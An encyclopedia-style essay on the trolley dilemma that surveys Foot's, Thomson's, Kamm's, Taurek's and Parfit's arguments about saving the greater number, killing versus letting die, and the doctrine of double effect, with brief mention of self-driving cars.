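# Saving Five People or One: The Trolley Dilemma and Whether Machines Should Settle It

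## The dilemma and its main versions

The trolley dilemma is a family of imaginary cases in moral philosophy in which an agent can save five people only by doing something that kills someone else. In the Driver Case, the brakes of a trolley (tram) have failed and five workmen are on the track ahead. The driver cannot stop, but he can steer onto a spur, where the trolley will kill one workman. In the Transplant Case, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs: two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. The surgeon could save all five by cutting up a healthy young man with the right blood type who has come in for his yearly check-up, but the man refuses. In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) reported that everyone she had asked said the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not operate.

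Yet in both the track and hospital cases, one person dies if the agent acts and five die if he does not. The numbers therefore cannot justify the opposite answers, and the philosophical problem is to find what could and to show that it is a good reason. Saying only that the driver should turn does not solve this problem. As Lillehammer notes at the outset of *The Trolley Problem*, a volume of essays with the same title as Thomson's article, the problem proper arises from comparing two examples. The course notes *Thomson’s Other Method of Trolley Cases* also distinguish between the question of why the driver may turn while the surgeon may not operate and the question of what causes people to think so. Disgust at the surgery, for example, might explain why people think so without justifying their view.

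People have since applied the cases to medical ethics, the ethics of war and the design of self-driving cars. Self-driving cars raised the question of whether a machine should make such a choice at all.

One response is to deny that the driver's case differs morally from the surgeon's. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available act has a better outcome. If one death is a better outcome than five, the driver should steer onto the spur, and by the same reasoning the surgeon should kill one person to save five. People who reject that conclusion about the surgeon usually believe in what philosophers call a side constraint, a limit on what one may do to a person that takes priority over producing a better outcome. Frances Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, stresses that a side constraint is more than an extra consideration to be weighed against the others. Suppose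 the wrongness of killing merely counted as much as three extra deaths. The operation would then count as four deaths and prevent five, so the surgeon should operate. Under a side constraint, that total does not justify operating. But people who accept the constraint must then explain why it does not also forbid the driver to steer onto the spur.

### From the tram to the footbridge

The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) introduced the tram driver in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, where she was testing the principle that harm someone intends as a means or an end is harder to justify than equal harm he only foresees. Philosophers already had a favourite example to support this principle, in which a mob demands a culprit for a crime and a judge can prevent its bloody revenge only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Mahon (2021), in *Murderer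 At The Switch*, traces the story to a 1957 article by H. J. McCloskey, where a sheriff can avert race riots by framing a Black man whom he knows to be innocent. Foot compared the judge with a pilot choosing where to crash, then replaced the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram to make the cases more alike. She also gave the mob five hostages, so that both cases involved a choice between five lives and one.

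Foot also tested whether the judge's act appals us because it corrupts justice. She replaced the judge with a private person who kills an innocent man and passes him off as the criminal, and she found the idea no less horrifying. Much of the later literature consists of removing one feature of a case in this way to see whether the judgement changes.

Foot's own explanation distinguished negative duties from positive ones, terms still used in the debate. A negative duty is a duty not to injure people, for instance by killing or robbing them. A positive duty is a duty to bring aid, as parents must to their children, and Foot extended the term to cover charity. Letting distant strangers starve breaches a positive duty, if it breaches any, while sending them poisoned food would breach a negative one. She thought negative duties were generally stricter, and based her account of the driver and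 the judge on that.

The same article contains an earlier version of the surgeon case, a proposal to kill one man and make from his body a serum that would save several others. Mahon points out that Foot never directly compared this case with the tram. Thomson (1976) did so in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*. She replaced the serum with transplanted organs, asked why the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not take the organs, and called this "the trolley problem".

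Thomson then added two cases of her own. In one, the driver has died of shock and a passenger can turn the trolley. In 1985 she replaced the passenger with a bystander, someone out for a stroll who finds himself next to a switch, so that the person choosing clearly had no part in setting the trolley in motion. This is the Switch Case. In the Footbridge Case, the person choosing stands on a bridge over the track, with the trolley approaching and the five workmen beyond. Only a very heavy weight in its path will stop the trolley, and the only one within reach is a large man leaning over the railing. If he were shoved onto the track, the trolley would kill him and stop. Thomson judged in 1985 that the bystander may throw the switch, and everybody she asked said that nobody may shove the man.

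The two additions make it harder to dismiss the puzzle by appealing to a driver's special responsibility for the trolley or a surgeon's special duties to people who come for check-ups. The bystander has no such job, and the footbridge case involves no surgeon. In 1985 Thomson therefore restated the problem with the bystander in the driver's place. Lillehammer notes that Thomson later regretted giving one name to two problems, though she did not think it had done much damage.

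The way an author words the choice can mislead readers. Mahon quotes a passage in which the Kant scholar Paul Guyer imagines a train heading for a van with six people in it, and a switch that would send it into a car with one. Guyer describes the person at the switch as having to decide "between saving one and saving six". This wording makes the case sound like another of Foot's examples, in which nobody kills anybody: a doctor has one dose of a scarce drug and can give it all to one patient or a fifth of it to each of five. Mahon describes throwing the switch as killing one person, which is also accurate. "May you save six rather than one?" and "May you kill one person so that six will live?" are about the same act, but the first plays down the killing and the second plays down the rescue, so a fairer question would mention both.

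Wording can differ between versions without being slanted. In Thomson's 1976 text, the driver who refrains from turning the trolley is "killing the five", while the passenger who refrains is "letting the five die". She chose different verbs because she thought the two men would be doing different things.

### What the stories hold fixed

All the versions share certain assumptions, and critics often mistake them for carelessness. They are there for a purpose.

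One stipulation is that the outcomes are certain. Foot pointed out that in real life the man on the narrow track might cling to a foothold in the side of the tunnel as the tram went by, and the driver would not then jump off and kill him with a crowbar. The judge, however, needs his victim dead, and if hanging fails he must find another way to kill him. Suppose the workman had a one in five chance of escaping. Steering towards him would then cause 0.8 expected deaths, compared with one in the judge's case, and a sceptic could attribute the whole difference in our judgements to that gap. If death is certain in both cases and our judgements still differ, the likelihood of death is not the reason. Thomson also makes the outcomes certain, by putting steep banks beside the track and making the surgeon so good that his transplants never fail.

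The stories also rule out any third option. The brakes are dead, the surgeon is almost out of time, and the bridge has no other heavy object on it. Otherwise the sensible answer would nearly always be to look for another way, which wouldn't tell us whether one person may be sacrificed to save five. Ruling out every alternative is harder than it looks. Mahon reports an observation by a former student, Elizabeth Brassfield, about the 1976 version of the Transplant Case, in which five patients of the same rare blood type each need a different organ. Any one of them has the four organs that the others need, so the surgeon could kill a patient who is dying anyway and save the other four without harming the healthy man. To restore the intended dilemma, an author has to add a detail, for example that the illness has made the patients' other organs unfit for transplant.

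The dilemma also assumes that the people do not differ in any way that matters. Kamm makes each of the five "equal in all morally relevant respects" to the one. Thomson uses the phrase "other things being equal" and gives an example of what it rules out. The five might be Mafia members dressed as workmen, who have tied the one to the spur in the hope that somebody will run him over. Most of us would then hesitate to throw the switch, for reasons unrelated to how many people die or how they die.

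Finally, the one person has not agreed to die. If the young man in the clinic had offered his organs, the question would be whether a surgeon may accept them. Thomson does not think the workman on the spur agreed to die by taking a job on tracks he knew were dangerous. No employer asks workmen to accept death for the sake of five people on another track, and turning the trolley would seem just as permissible if all six were small children. The two cases still differ slightly, because the young man refuses aloud, whereas nobody asks the workman. In a stricter comparison, the workman would shout his refusal from the spur.

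### May, must and would

People discussing these cases often conflate three questions: whether it is permissible to sacrifice one person, whether morality requires it, and what a given person would do.

Everyone Thomson asked about the Driver Case agreed that the driver may turn. Some said that he must, while others denied this and felt some discomfort at his turning at all. Thomson held only that he may turn, whereas Foot had written that he must steer towards the one. Philosophers still disagree about the Switch Case. As Lillehammer reports, Helen Frowe has argued that the bystander must throw the switch, because people have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden themselves. Peter Graham finds that premise implausible and holds that the bystander may leave the switch alone. By 2008, Thomson had decided that the bystander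 must not throw it.

Every morally required act is permissible, but a permissible act need not be required. Thomson defended the view in 1985 that turning the trolley is permissible but not a duty. A consequentialist cannot hold that view here, because when there are only two options and their outcomes are unequal, the act with the better outcome is both permissible and obligatory. If a respondent only answers "yes" when asked whether the driver *should* turn, a researcher cannot tell which of these views the respondent holds.

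Saying what someone would do is a prediction. A person might believe she has a duty to throw the switch, yet freeze with her hand on it. Another might push the man off the bridge in a panic and condemn himself for it for the rest of his life. Their behavior is not evidence about what is permissible, and an argument about permissibility is a poor guide to how either will behave.

### Whether such artificial cases can teach anything

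Many people lose patience with the more elaborate versions of the dilemma. In *Thought experiment 10*, Edmonds (2025), who wrote a book on the Footbridge Case, finds some of the later scenarios so convoluted that he doubts whether the intuitions they elicit deserve any credence. Kleingeld, in *Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, lists more systematic critics, including Gerd Gigerenzer and Kwame Anthony Appiah, who suspect that our moral rules of thumb become unreliable in artificial situations. In psychology, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) fear that researchers in their own field are learning how people respond to a narrow set of stimuli, but too little about moral judgement in daily life.

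Kamm replies that the cases are artificial in the way that laboratory experiments are. Two moral theories may agree about almost every ordinary situation, so choosing between them requires a case in which one permits an act and the other forbids it. If ordinary life does not supply such a case, somebody has to construct it. Some critics would rather philosophers worked to ensure that real people never face such choices. Kamm in effect allows that this may be worth doing but holds that it would not help anyone decide which theory is correct.

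The reply is reasonable, but the cases do not always meet the standard it sets. A controlled experiment changes one thing at a time. *Revisiting External Validity*, which reports four studies of trolley problems as psychological material, objects that the variants usually differ in several ways at once. The Driver and Transplant Cases differ in the agent's profession, the source of the danger, the spoken refusal and the use of a knife. The Switch and Footbridge Cases match more closely, although pushing a man is still more intimate than pulling a lever. Kamm addresses that difference with a variant in which the driver presses a button and a device topples the man from the bridge. She thinks this is just as impermissible. But an experiment also needs a trustworthy instrument, and the instrument here is the reader's own judgement, which Gigerenzer and Appiah distrust.

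Better controls would not answer the objection that the law professor Barbara Fried (2012) raises in *What does matter?*. She observes that trolley cases involve known outcomes, individual agents, identifiable victims close by and a one-time decision. Outside crime, virtually all the harm that people do to one another comes from useful activities that put unidentified strangers at some risk, and she argues that principles built on trolley cases cannot be applied to those activities. Her example in Stanford Law School's *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions* is driving. Lowering a speed limit from 55 miles an hour to 45 reduces the risk to cyclists and pedestrians, and lowering it to 35 or 10 would reduce it further, but some risk remains at any limit. A legislator cannot work out which limit to choose from a rule against killing one person to save five.

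Foot had a partial answer. She thought that outcomes in medicine are sometimes so certain that talk of probabilities would be quibbling, but this applies only to some operations and not to driving. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, in the collection that Lillehammer edited, go further and treat imposing a risk as itself a kind of harm. They hold that innocent people have a right against it, though other considerations can defeat that right. If they are correct, the distinctions that philosophers have drawn from trolley cases can apply to probable deaths as well as certain ones. That would still leave open whether those distinctions can be used to set a speed limit.

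## Whether five lives count for more than one

Arguments for turning the trolley usually start from the fact that five people are more than one. Whether that fact matters is easier to see in a case where nobody kills anybody, such as Foot's case of a doctor whose scarce drug can save either one patient or five others. Most people find it obvious that the doctor should save the five. Taurek (1977) denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?*, holding that the numbers are not in themselves a reason to save the five and that he would toss a coin if all six were strangers to him.

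Thomson was unsure whether Taurek would also toss a coin to decide where the trolley goes, since Taurek was writing about whom to save, not whom to kill. Even if he would, the trolley problem would remain. Hardly anyone would let the surgeon toss a coin to decide whether to kill the young man in the clinic, so we would still need to explain why the driver may toss one when the surgeon may not.

### Taurek's case for the coin

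Taurek's opponent argues that five deaths are worse than one, and that the doctor, who can prevent the five or the one but not both, must prevent whichever is worse. Taurek rejects the claim that five deaths are worse. He supposes that the one patient, David, owns the drug. If someone urged David to give it up because five deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and each of the five could say the same of theirs. Taurek could not make good sense of an outcome being simply worse, without being worse for someone or for some purpose.

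The opponent may answer that the five losses add up to a larger one. But nobody suffers the total, Taurek replies, just as many people's mild headaches do not give anyone a migraine. He would count if the things at risk were valuable objects. If a fire threatened five of them in one room and one in another, he would rescue the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. A person's death matters to him because of what that person loses. His argument for the coin then runs as follows:

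1. A death matters to the rescuer because of what it means to the person who dies.
2. Each of the six stands to lose one life, and nobody loses more by dying in company.
3. By saving the five, the rescuer therefore spares no one a greater loss than the loss he lets David suffer.
4. He cares equally about all six and has no special obligation to any of them.
5. He therefore has no reason to prefer either side, and he best expresses his equal concern by giving everyone the same chance.

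Taurek says he would toss a coin even to decide between saving fifty people and saving one. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, doubts that Taurek meant the coin toss as a duty. On Doggett's reading, the rescuer must save somebody but may choose either group, with or without tossing a coin.

Taurek also argues that if David owns the drug, he may take it himself. Taurek infers that anyone else who owns it may take David's side and give it to him. Many people would also allow a rescuer to save a friend instead of five strangers. Yet friendship would not release an army doctor from a duty to treat five soldiers. Taurek concludes that if friendship is enough to release the rescuer, the rescuer had no duty to the five in the first place.

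This second argument has a troubling implication, which Taurek accepts. He thinks a man may keep his own arm even if a stranger will die as a result. It follows that a third person, who would lose nothing either way, may save that man's arm and let the stranger die.

### Parfit's replies

In *Innumerate Ethics*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1978) thought that few people would follow Taurek that far, and that nobody has to. David may be permitted to save *himself*, but a third party who saves David is saving someone else. Philosophers call such a permission agent-relative, because it depends on who is acting. A permission to save a friend, at least a close one, is also agent-relative, because the rescuer would suffer a terrible loss if someone he loved died. So one can hold that David may keep his drug but that a stranger must give his to the five. Taurek never explains why David's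 permission should extend to everybody else, and his second argument fails without that step.

Parfit says that people can prefer the worse of two outcomes without being at fault if the better one would require too great a sacrifice from them, so David's wish to live does not show that five deaths are no worse than one. And if no outcome were ever simply worse than another, Taurek's reasoning against saving the five would imply that, special obligations aside, we have no moral reason to prevent even what is bad for everyone.

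Parfit's answer about totals starts with one person, who might sensibly judge that fifty mild headaches would be worse for him than one migraine, although he would never feel all fifty at once. If suffering can add up without being felt all at once, Parfit sees no reason why a single person must feel all of it. On his view, fifty headaches in fifty people are therefore also more suffering than one.

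Deaths are harder to treat in this way, because nobody can experience five deaths and judge how much worse they are than one. Taurek could also grant that five deaths involve more loss than one and still deny that the rescuer should care about the total. Parfit finds this position implausible, because it implies that a harm to one person is as bad as the same harm to a million. He also denies that equal concern requires flipping a coin, arguing that "more count for more" because each person "counts for one".

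### Breaking a tie

Many philosophers who reject consequentialism cannot simply adopt Parfit's reply, because they object to adding up benefits to many people to justify a grave loss to one. A duty to save the five seems to require that kind of addition. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and two moral methods*, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon have tried to justify the duty without it.

Doggett explains their argument with three patients. If only Alan needs the drug, the rescuer must save him. If Bob needs it too and there is enough for only one of them, the rescuer may save either. In a third case, Christine also needs the drug, and the rescuer can save her together with Bob but not with Alan. If he still treats the two sides as equal, or tosses a coin between them, he is deciding exactly as he would have without her, and Scanlon thinks Christine could fairly complain that her life has made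 no difference. Alan's claim balances Bob's, so hers should break the tie. With five people against one, one of the five claims balances the single claim, and four are left over.

But Christine's claim is no stronger than Alan's. If the rescuer only ever compares one person with one other, Alan ties with Bob and also with Christine. Her claim makes a difference only if the rescuer combines it with Bob's, so that the two together outweigh Alan's. As Brooks observes, the rescuer would be saving the greater number only by adding up losses or benefits to different people. Scanlon had hoped to avoid such adding. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) quotes his later admission that he had found this part of his book the "least satisfactory".

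Doggett also denies that Taurek's view ignores Christine. Once she arrives, the rescuer may save her, and he must if he saves Bob. If a fourth patient, Diane, then joined Bob and Christine, the rescuer would still have to save the same side under Scanlon's own rule, yet nobody concludes that Diane counts for nothing.

Another of Doggett's cases challenges the tie-breaker itself. Fred and George will die without medicine, and there is enough to save only one of them. George needs slightly less than Fred, so saving him would leave enough to save Helga's finger. If any extra claim could break a tie, the rescuer would have to save George. Doggett thinks the rescuer may save Fred, and Kamm agrees, because taking away Fred's chance of life for so small a gain would not show him enough respect. But a defender of tie-breaking then has to say how large a loss must be to break a tie. Doggett suspects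 that we call a loss large enough only when we already think it settles whom to save. He ends by siding with Taurek. A more moderate conclusion is that claims add up when they are comparably serious, which preserves the duty to save the five but openly relies on adding.

Otsuka's *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* describes a problem for anyone who refuses to add up different people's losses. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer has three pills. For each of the first three people, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. For the fourth, each pill restores one limb. The rescuer compares people only one against one, and always prefers to prevent the greater loss. She starts by giving a pill to each of the first three. Moving one pill to the fourth person would cost somebody two limbs and give him only one, so she prefers not to. The same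 reasoning counts against moving the second pill, and then the third, which makes giving him all three the worst option. But when she compares that option directly with the one she started from, the fourth person stands to gain three limbs and each of the others at most two. His is the strongest single claim, so she should give him all three pills. Her preferences are therefore circular, and whichever option she chooses, she prefers another.

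Otsuka thinks this is a problem for Scanlon's view as well as for people who deny that numbers count. Taurek can avoid it because he does not accept that a rescuer must prevent the greater of two losses, which is also why he thinks a rescuer may save one man's arm and let another man die. Most people will find it easier to accept adding up lives than to accept that.

### A coin or a weighted lottery

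Someone who thinks that numbers count may still want to give the one person a chance. *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (Otsuka, 2000) describes the ideal behind the coin toss, which is that we treat people with equal concern only if everyone has an equal and positive chance of rescue. A weighted lottery is a compromise in which the rescuer draws one of the six names at random and saves that person, along with anyone else he can reach on the same side.

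| Procedure | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Hold a weighted lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4 1/3 |

Only a coin toss gives everyone the same chance of being saved. In the weighted lottery, each person adds one sixth to his own side's chance, so nobody can complain that his presence made no difference. In *On Giving a Chance to Minorities*, Reich defends saving one person instead of five when such a lottery selects him. Scanlon grants that the lottery takes everyone into account, but he sees no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by leaving the result to chance once the rescuer has given each claim its weight.

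The two lotteries differ greatly in how many people they save on average. With *n* people on one side and one on the other, a coin toss saves (*n* − 1)/2 fewer people on average than going straight to the larger group. The weighted lottery saves (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) fewer, which is always less than one. For fifty against one, the coin toss saves 24.5 fewer people and the weighted lottery about 0.96 fewer. These figures are averages, and fifty people still die if the lottery picks the one.

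Parfit agrees that there is some reason to flip a coin, even when the choice is between one stranger's life and another's arm, because it gives the second stranger a chance to keep the arm. He thinks the risk of a death outweighs that reason, as does the risk of four extra deaths when the choice is between five lives and one. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that numbers count but suggests that a coin might be right when the groups are nearly equal, such as 1,000,000 people against 1,000,001. On average, half a life more would be lost, but a million people would get a chance of being saved that they would not otherwise have.

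### Choosing a policy before knowing one's place

Taurek himself described a way to favour the larger group without calling its loss worse. A volcano threatens an island, with many people at the north end and a few at the south. The captain of the only rescue ship must choose which group to reach first. Taurek allows that the captain may have a duty to sail north, because the ship is not his own. The people with equal claims on it could have agreed to save the greater number before any of them knew where he would be. Each would have agreed for his own sake, since the policy gave him the best chance of rescue.

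The same reasoning applies to six workmen who draw lots each morning, five for the main track and one for the spur. Suppose they must choose a policy for runaway trolleys before they draw. If they choose to turn the trolley, a workman survives unless he draws the spur, a chance of 5/6. If they choose to leave it alone, he survives only if he draws the spur, a chance of 1/6. Tossing a coin each time would give him 1/2, and a weighted lottery 13/18, or about 0.72. A workman who wants to live and knows nothing about his place should therefore prefer turning the trolley to the alternatives. He compares only his own chances, so he never has to add his loss to anyone else's.

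This kind of argument suits rules fixed in advance, such as a railway's emergency procedures or the rules programmed into a vehicle. The rule's writer doesn't know whom it will harm and can give everyone the same reason for it. The argument carries less weight when a bystander has to improvise. The man on the spur can say that he never agreed to such a policy, even if he would have agreed if asked that morning. Even Taurek's captain relies on an agreement that may be only hypothetical.

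The odds also have to be the same for everyone. If one workman is always on the spur, a policy of turning gives him no chance when a trolley runs away towards the other five. Taurek makes this point about islanders who live permanently in the south and would be paying for a ship that always goes north first. They could reasonably demand a fairer policy or a lower contribution. Parfit answers that the people who benefit should pay the others' share. He notes that it would be just as unfair to charge David for a rescue service that would never save his umbrella, yet nobody would toss a coin between an umbrella and five lives. But compensation does little for someone about to die. Munoz-Dardé, who asks how numbers should affect social policy, looks instead at how much each person can reasonably claim from others.

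Even with equal odds, the argument seems to justify too much. Imagine six people who know that five of them will one day need organs and the sixth will stay healthy, but don't know who the healthy one will be. Each has a 5/6 chance of survival if surgeons may kill the healthy person, and a 1/6 chance if they may not. The odds are the same as on the track, so the reasoning that supports turning the trolley also supports the operation in the Transplant Case.

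The story could stipulate that nobody avoids the clinic and that the six settle the policy in childhood, before anyone has symptoms. This would answer the objections that real people would stop going for check-ups and that healthy people already know they are healthy. A consequentialist may accept the result. Anyone who keeps the ban on killing for organs has to say that a killing can be wrong even under a policy that gave its victim the best odds of survival. Those odds then cannot be enough to justify turning the trolley either.

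## Killing, letting die, and using someone as a means

If neither the number of lives nor the odds of survival can explain why turning the trolley is justified and the surgeon's act is not, the difference may lie in how each act would cause the one death. Philosophers have long defended two proposals. One is that killing people is harder to justify than letting them die. The other is the doctrine of double effect, under which it matters whether the agent intends the harm or only foresees it. Foot was testing this doctrine when she introduced the tram driver.

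Foot pointed out that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is different from the distinction between intending and accepting it. The two are easy to confuse because we usually intend the harm we do and only accept the harm we allow. But a man who wants someone dead may get his wish by letting him die, while the driver who steers onto the spur kills a workman whose death he does not want.

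### Killing and letting die

Letting something happen, in the sense that matters here, means not stopping a process already under way when one could, such as a leaking tap. Foot set aside another sense, which is removing an obstacle, as when someone lets water out by pulling a plug. She also denied that letting something happen is the same as not acting, since an actor who fails to turn up for a performance usually spoils it himself rather than letting it be spoiled.

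The driver resembles this actor. Thomson thought that if he just sits there and doesn't turn the trolley, he still drives it into five people and kills them, though she found it hard to say why. She later compared him with a motorist whose brakes fail and who takes his hands off the wheel. If the motorist runs down five people, he can hardly claim that he merely let them die. Kamm is less sure, because a driver who has lost control might only be letting a runaway trolley kill people, but she grants the point for the sake of argument.

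On this understanding, Foot's two kinds of duty conflict in different ways from case to case.

| Case | To save the five, the agent must | Otherwise the agent will | Duties in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce drug | let one die | let five die | aid against aid |
| Driver Case | kill one | kill five | not injuring against not injuring |
| Transplant Case | kill one | let five die | not injuring against aid |
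| Switch Case | kill one | let five die | not injuring against aid |

When two duties of the same kind conflict, Foot thought the agent should do the least injury or give the most aid. When the duty not to injure conflicts with the duty to aid, she thought the first usually prevails. Even parents, whose duty to feed their children is as strict as any duty of aid, may not commit murder to get the food. But she thought letting someone die can be as wrong as killing, since a man who starves his child to death is as much a murderer as one who uses poison. She also did not claim that killing one person could never be right, however many lives depended on it.

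This account explains the Driver and Transplant Cases well. But the Switch Case has the same entries in the table as the Transplant Case, because a bystander who leaves the switch alone lets five people die but kills nobody. If the surgeon may not operate because killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander may not throw the switch either. In 1985 Thomson thought it clear enough that the bystander may throw it, and concluded that the explanation was wrong.

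Thomson also tested the rule about killing fewer people by making the surgeon responsible for his patients' illness. In one version he was overworked and carelessly gave all five a chemical that destroyed their organs. In another he poisoned them for their money and now repents. If they die, he will have killed five people, so he must choose between having killed five and killing one. Yet he still may not cut up the young man. One could reply that the rule applies only when both killings are still to come, as they are for the driver. This saves the rule, but Thomson asked why the present tense should matter so much.

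Kamm imagines a driver who is thrown from the trolley and lands beside a switch. He set the trolley in motion, so he will have killed the five if it hits them, but if he does nothing now, he only lets them die. She believes he is permitted to throw the switch. Foot's account could allow this if it permitted people to kill one person to avoid having killed five. But that change would also permit the surgeon who poisoned his patients to operate.

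### Thomson's change of mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson gave up her judgement about the bystander. She imagined a switch that works in two directions. If the bystander throws it to the right, the trolley kills one workman. If he throws it to the left, it comes down the track he is standing on and kills him. He can also do nothing and let the five die. Her argument, as Kamm and Shaver (2011), in *Thomson’s Trolley Switch*, set it out, runs roughly as follows:

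1. If someone wants to do a good deed and can pay its cost himself, he may not make somebody else pay, other things being equal.
2. The bystander therefore may not turn the trolley onto the workman when he could turn it onto himself.
3. Morality does not require him to give his life for the five, so he may let them die.
4. In the ordinary Switch Case he cannot turn the trolley onto himself. But if he would not have done so given the chance, he cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to make the workman pay.
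5. If he would have done so, he is an unusual altruist. The workman need not be one, and has not agreed to die.
6. Either way, he must leave the switch alone.

Thomson still thought that the driver must turn. If he does not, he kills five people unjustly, whereas a bystander who lets them die does them no injustice. She also held that the driver, unlike the bystander, has a duty to turn the trolley onto himself if he can. Her new view would vindicate Foot. The bystander would not be permitted to turn the trolley or to push the man off the bridge, so there would be no difference between those two cases to explain.

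The argument depends heavily on the fourth step. Shaver objects that an act can be permissible even if the agent is in no position to feel entitled to do it. If someone would not accept a blackened toenail to save five lives, he could hardly feel entitled to blacken a stranger's toenail to save them, yet he ought to do it if the five will otherwise die. A president who dodged the draft may feel awkward about introducing one, but whether it is permissible depends on the reasons for and against conscription. What the bystander would have done is evidence about his character. Shaver adds that a bystander who feels disqualified could hand the switch to someone who would have sacrificed herself. If only the fourth step stood in the way, she could then turn the trolley, and it would be strange for the workman's life to depend on which of them held the lever.

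The fifth step does not depend on the bystander's character, but it adds no new consideration. As Shaver notes, people who thought the bystander may turn the trolley already knew that the workman had not consented.

Shaver also considers a better version of the argument that does not depend on the bystander's willingness. It says that the bystander may impose a harm on someone else only if he would have had a duty to bear it himself, so he may blacken the toenail but not turn the trolley. It is hard to see why anyone should accept this rule. A person may refuse to die for five strangers because he may give his own life special weight, the kind of agent-relative permission that Parfit used against Taurek. That permission does not explain why he must give special weight to the life of a workman he has never met.

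Kamm offers cases in which people may impose on others what they need not accept themselves. A swimmer may keep the life preserver he needs, even if five people drown. But if he has a spare one, he may throw it to the five instead of to a sixth person, who will then drown. Thomson could answer that he only lets the sixth person die. If so, what matters is whether he kills, and the principle about accepting the same loss oneself does not explain the case. Kamm also thinks someone may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it towards one other person, even if he would not do so if it would bounce towards him. The person in danger may send the trolley back if he can. He has no duty to let himself be killed merely because someone else is permitted to kill him.

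### What the driver may not do

Thomson's later view relies on the principle that a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead. Kamm challenges this with a push-button version of the Footbridge Case, in which a driver is about to kill five people but could instead press a button that topples one man to his death. Thomson's principle implies that he must press the button. Kamm thinks he may not, although he may steer towards the workman on the spur.

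Kamm argues that any special responsibility the driver has for driving the trolley well, which would cover steering but not toppling people, cannot explain why he must leave the man on the bridge alone. The driver would certainly have to topple a rock from the bridge if that would stop the trolley and hurt nobody, even though rocks are not his responsibility either. If her judgements are right, the contrast between killing and letting die cannot be the whole explanation, because the driver would be killing one instead of five whichever method he used.

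Kamm also gives an argument for Thomson's conclusion that she considers stronger than Thomson's own. In her example, a trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will disconnect a life-support machine that he owns. He has been using the machine to keep five strangers alive, though he has no duty to. Kamm thinks he should turn the trolley right, and she counts disconnecting his own machine as letting the five die. But if he should let five die here rather than kill one, it is hard to see why he may kill one rather than let five die in the Switch Case.

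Her tentative answer is that the strangers on the machine have no claim to his continued help, and so no complaint if the trolley ends it. The five on the track can complain about the trolley hitting them, even if they cannot demand that this bystander stop it. This may be right, but it depends heavily on the idea of a complaint. Kamm admits that the wind might have set the trolley moving, and then the five would have a complaint but no one to complain about.

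### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a man may defend himself with a blow that kills his attacker, provided he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a modern Catholic version from 1949, in which an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

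1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good one comes about.
4. There is a serious enough reason to accept the bad effect.

People here intend only their ends and the means they choose to reach them, though they can regret the means. In Foot's example, we may lock up dangerous people for our own safety and regret having to do it. The Catholic tradition always forbids intentionally killing an innocent person, while secular versions only require a stronger justification for intended harm than for harm that is a side effect. Many versions also require the agent to keep the harm as small as possible.

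Turning the trolley in the Switch Case meets all four conditions. The act is neutral in itself, the bystander wants the trolley to miss the five, the workman's death does not help save them, and saving five lives is a serious reason to act. The surgeon and the person on the footbridge have the same reason, but on the usual reading they fail the second and third conditions because they kill one person as a means of saving five.

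To test whether an agent uses someone in this way, Thomson suggested imagining that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. The bystander could still save the five, but the surgeon would have no organs to transplant and the person on the bridge would have no weight to drop. Thomson thought the test too simple, partly because of the Loop Case, in which the side track curves back towards the five.

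Bombing is another standard example. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the explosion will kill just as many civilians nearby. The doctrine explains why many people condemn only the terror bomber.

An act that causes a death can be wrong even if the person who does it only foresees the death and doesn't intend it. Foot recalls merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and imagines gravediggers who hand out the same oil to get more business. Only the gravediggers want people to die, but the merchants are murderers too, because earning a living is not a serious enough reason to poison people.

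### Gas, bombs and falling ceilings

Foot's main objection to the doctrine is the Gas Case. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death is no use to anyone, so it is a side effect, like the death of the workman on the spur. Yet Foot thought the hospital may not make the gas, and she expected the dead man's relatives to win if they sued. Her own account forbids it because the staff would be injuring one patient to aid the others. Kamm gives a similar case in which the driver could stop the trolley with a bomb, but a fragment would kill a bystander.

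A defender of the doctrine can reply that it was never supposed to condemn every wrongful killing, and that the ban on intended harm can be correct even if a separate rule forbids making the gas. This reply saves the doctrine from refutation but reduces what it can explain. If the death is a side effect in both the Gas Case and the Switch Case, that cannot explain why turning the trolley is permissible. Foot's distinction does not separate the two cases either, because the bystander also injures one person to aid five.

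Thomson looked for a difference by altering the Gas Case. In her version, the five patients are recovering well, but the ceiling is about to fall on them. The staff could hold it up with a pump that would send lethal fumes into the sixth patient's room. She thought it would be wrong to start the pump. But if fumes from a neighbouring building were already drifting towards the five, she thought it would be permissible to deflect the fumes towards the one. The bystander likewise makes an existing danger threaten fewer people, whereas the pump creates a new danger.

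Pushing the man off the bridge also makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five. Thomson ruled this out by adding that the method of redirecting the danger must not itself violate the one person's rights. Shoving a man violates his rights even if he lands unhurt. She thought wobbling the handrail until he falls was no better, since it works only by toppling him.

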